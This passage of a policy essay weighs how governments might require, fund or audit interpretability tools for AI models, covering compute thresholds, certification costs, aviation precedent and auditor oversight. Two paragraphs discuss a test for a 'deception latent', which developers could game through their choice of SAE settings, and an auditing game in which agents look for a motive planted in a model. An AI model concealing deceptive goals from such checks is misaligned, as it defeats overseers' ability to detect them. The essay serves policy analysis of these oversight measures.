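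Both kinds of threshold exclude nearly all of the models for which people have published interpretability tools. Google trained Gemma 2 9B with about 4.3 × 10²³ operations, by the earlier estimate, which is less than a two-hundredth of the states' threshold and less than a twentieth of the EU's. People who fine-tune somebody else's frontier model also seem to fall outside California's law, which covers only those who themselves use, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass its threshold. These laws therefore give regulators little power over the thousands of derivatives on Hugging Face, where a cheap shared tool would help most.

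### Certifying the process, the family or the model

A regulator that wants more than reports has to decide what to approve. It could certify the developer's process, as Illinois's audit roughly does. It could certify one model in a family and approve similar ones with lighter checks, as the EU code does. Or it could test every model in full.

Suppose an audit of a developer's process costs $1 million a year, a full outside test costs $136,000 and a set of quick benchmarks costs $10,000. These figures are invented. One developer releases 30 models in a year, three of them more capable than anything it has released before. Another releases a single new model.

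| What the regulator certifies | Developer with 30 models | Developer with one model |
|---|---|---|
| The process | $1 million | $1 million |
| The family | $678,000 | $136,000 |
| Every model | $4.1 million | $136,000 |

For the larger developer, testing every model costs six times as much as testing by family. For the smaller one, the process audit costs more than seven times as much as a full test of its only model, so it makes sense that Illinois exempts companies below the revenue threshold. Audits and tests also find different problems. A process audit could reveal that staff ignore their own procedures, but a company can follow a poor plan faithfully and still release a dangerous model. A test of the model might catch that danger, but it would miss most problems with how the company uses its models internally.

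Aviation regulators certify at all these levels. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design with a type certificate, the manufacturer's production system with a production certificate, and each finished aircraft with an airworthiness certificate. A manufacturer that changes an approved design can apply for an amended type certificate instead of a new one. According to the FAA, a new type can take five to nine years to certify, and an amendment typically takes three to five. If time is a fair guide to cost, the repeat share is almost 0.6, even in an industry with detailed standards and decades of practice.

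A regulator that has approved an AI model doesn't need to inspect each copy, because the parameters are identical until somebody changes them. Aircraft are harder to certify in this respect, since two of the same type can differ if a worker fitted a part badly.

The comparison with aircraft fails in most other respects. An aircraft wing generally has to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, but nobody has an equivalent figure for how much deception to allow in a model. Aircraft engineers can usually work out which parts a change affects, while further training can alter all of a model's parameters. An owner needs approval to make a major change to an aircraft, but anyone can alter an open-weight model without asking. And a three-year process would outlast several generations of models.

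Aviation also shows how relief for similar designs can go wrong. In 2017 the FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX as an amendment to a design it had first approved in 1967. The new version had software that could push the plane's nose down without a pilot's command, and the FAA did not fully understand how the software worked. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. The EU's test for similar models has the same weakness, because it relies on the developer to recognise which differences matter.

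### Requiring interpretability or paying for it

If developers have too little reason to build tools that their competitors could also use, a government can pay for the tools. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* makes this case to the American government, mostly on national security grounds. It argues that agencies won't trust AI with important work if nobody understands how it reaches its answers. The memo proposes funding basic research through grants, prizes and tax credits; setting up joint research agreements in which companies and government laboratories look for weaknesses in AI systems and try to fix them; and giving preference to interpretable systems when agencies buy AI.

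Public money makes most sense where a tool would serve many users. By the earlier estimates, the computing for a lean suite of SAEs costs from about $2,000 for a 9-billion-parameter model to $10,000 for a very large one. Covering the hundred open-weight models that people modify most would therefore cost at most $1 million, plus salaries. If the repeat share stays high, the government would have to pay for new suites as new models appear, but it could afford to at these prices.

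The purchasing preference is harder to put into practice. The memo suggests counting an agency's lack of understanding of a system as part of the system's cost. Suppose one company offers an opaque system for $10 million and another offers a more interpretable one for $11 million. If the agency adds 15% to the first price for opacity, that price becomes $11.5 million and the second company wins. But someone has to set the percentage and decide which system is more interpretable. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that ranking companies' efforts is currently difficult and that standard measures may be premature. Until that changes, a company could win contracts by building a large suite of SAEs, even if its own staff never use them.

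A legal requirement to pass an interpretability test would face a worse version of the same problem. Suppose a law banned the release of any model with an active latent for deception. The developer could choose which layer to read, how large a dictionary to train and how strong a signal counts as active. It could also retrain the SAE from different random starts and submit whichever version showed the least evidence of deception. For Llama 3 8B, retraining this way replaced about 70% of the latents. Even an honest developer would have trouble complying, because a deception latent can also be active for innocent reasons.

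A regulator could instead test the tool by planting faults in copies of the model and setting a minimum share of them that the tool must find. Choosing that share is hard. In Anthropic's game with the planted motive, agents with an NLA succeeded in only 12 to 15% of runs, so a rule requiring 80% per run would exclude the best tool tried. If the rule allowed 20 runs, the same agents would have about a 94% chance of at least one correct report, but most of their reports would still be wrong. A sensible standard would therefore also have to limit false alarms, and nobody has agreed on such a standard.

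Regulators can impose some requirements without setting a passing score. The cheapest is to have developers disclose whether and how they used interpretability before release, an idea that the Federation of American Scientists credits to Amodei. Developers already write a report for each model, so this would add a few pages. A materially false statement about how a company manages catastrophic risk is already unlawful in California and will be in Illinois from January 2027, which should discourage some exaggeration. A regulator could also guarantee auditors access to activations and let them run their own software on the developer's computers. That would take some staff time and computing, and it would remain useful if today's tools went out of date.

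### Who checks the checkers

An outside check can also become a formality. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, a law it considers too narrow to have changed much. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked for audit reports from 391 employers in the city and found 18. Because the law lets employers decide for themselves whether their software counts, it is very hard to tell whether those without reports broke it.

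The same organisation's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is still hard to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. If lawmakers require a particular test too early, developers may spend their safety budgets on it even after researchers have found a better one. This applies especially to interpretability, where the leading tools have changed within two years.

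States are starting with the auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, one new California law sets up working groups to write standards for auditing organisations, and another creates a register and bars unregistered people from offering AI audits. Virginia has asked a commission to recommend a licensing system. These are sensible first steps, but Illinois will require audits from 2028, and its law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which barely exist for AI models, though they are well established for company accounts.

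Regulators also need to see the results. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that Illinois gives no state body an explicit right to an unredacted audit report. The developer decides what to remove, within legal limits. If the auditor found something worrying in a model's activations, the developer might well be able to withhold the details as a trade secret. Under the EU code, the AI Office receives each model report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The office also needs staff who can understand the report. The experts who chaired the code's drafting wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and recommended faster hiring and higher pay to compete for staff. Those salaries must be paid every year, whether or not the tools become a fixed cost.
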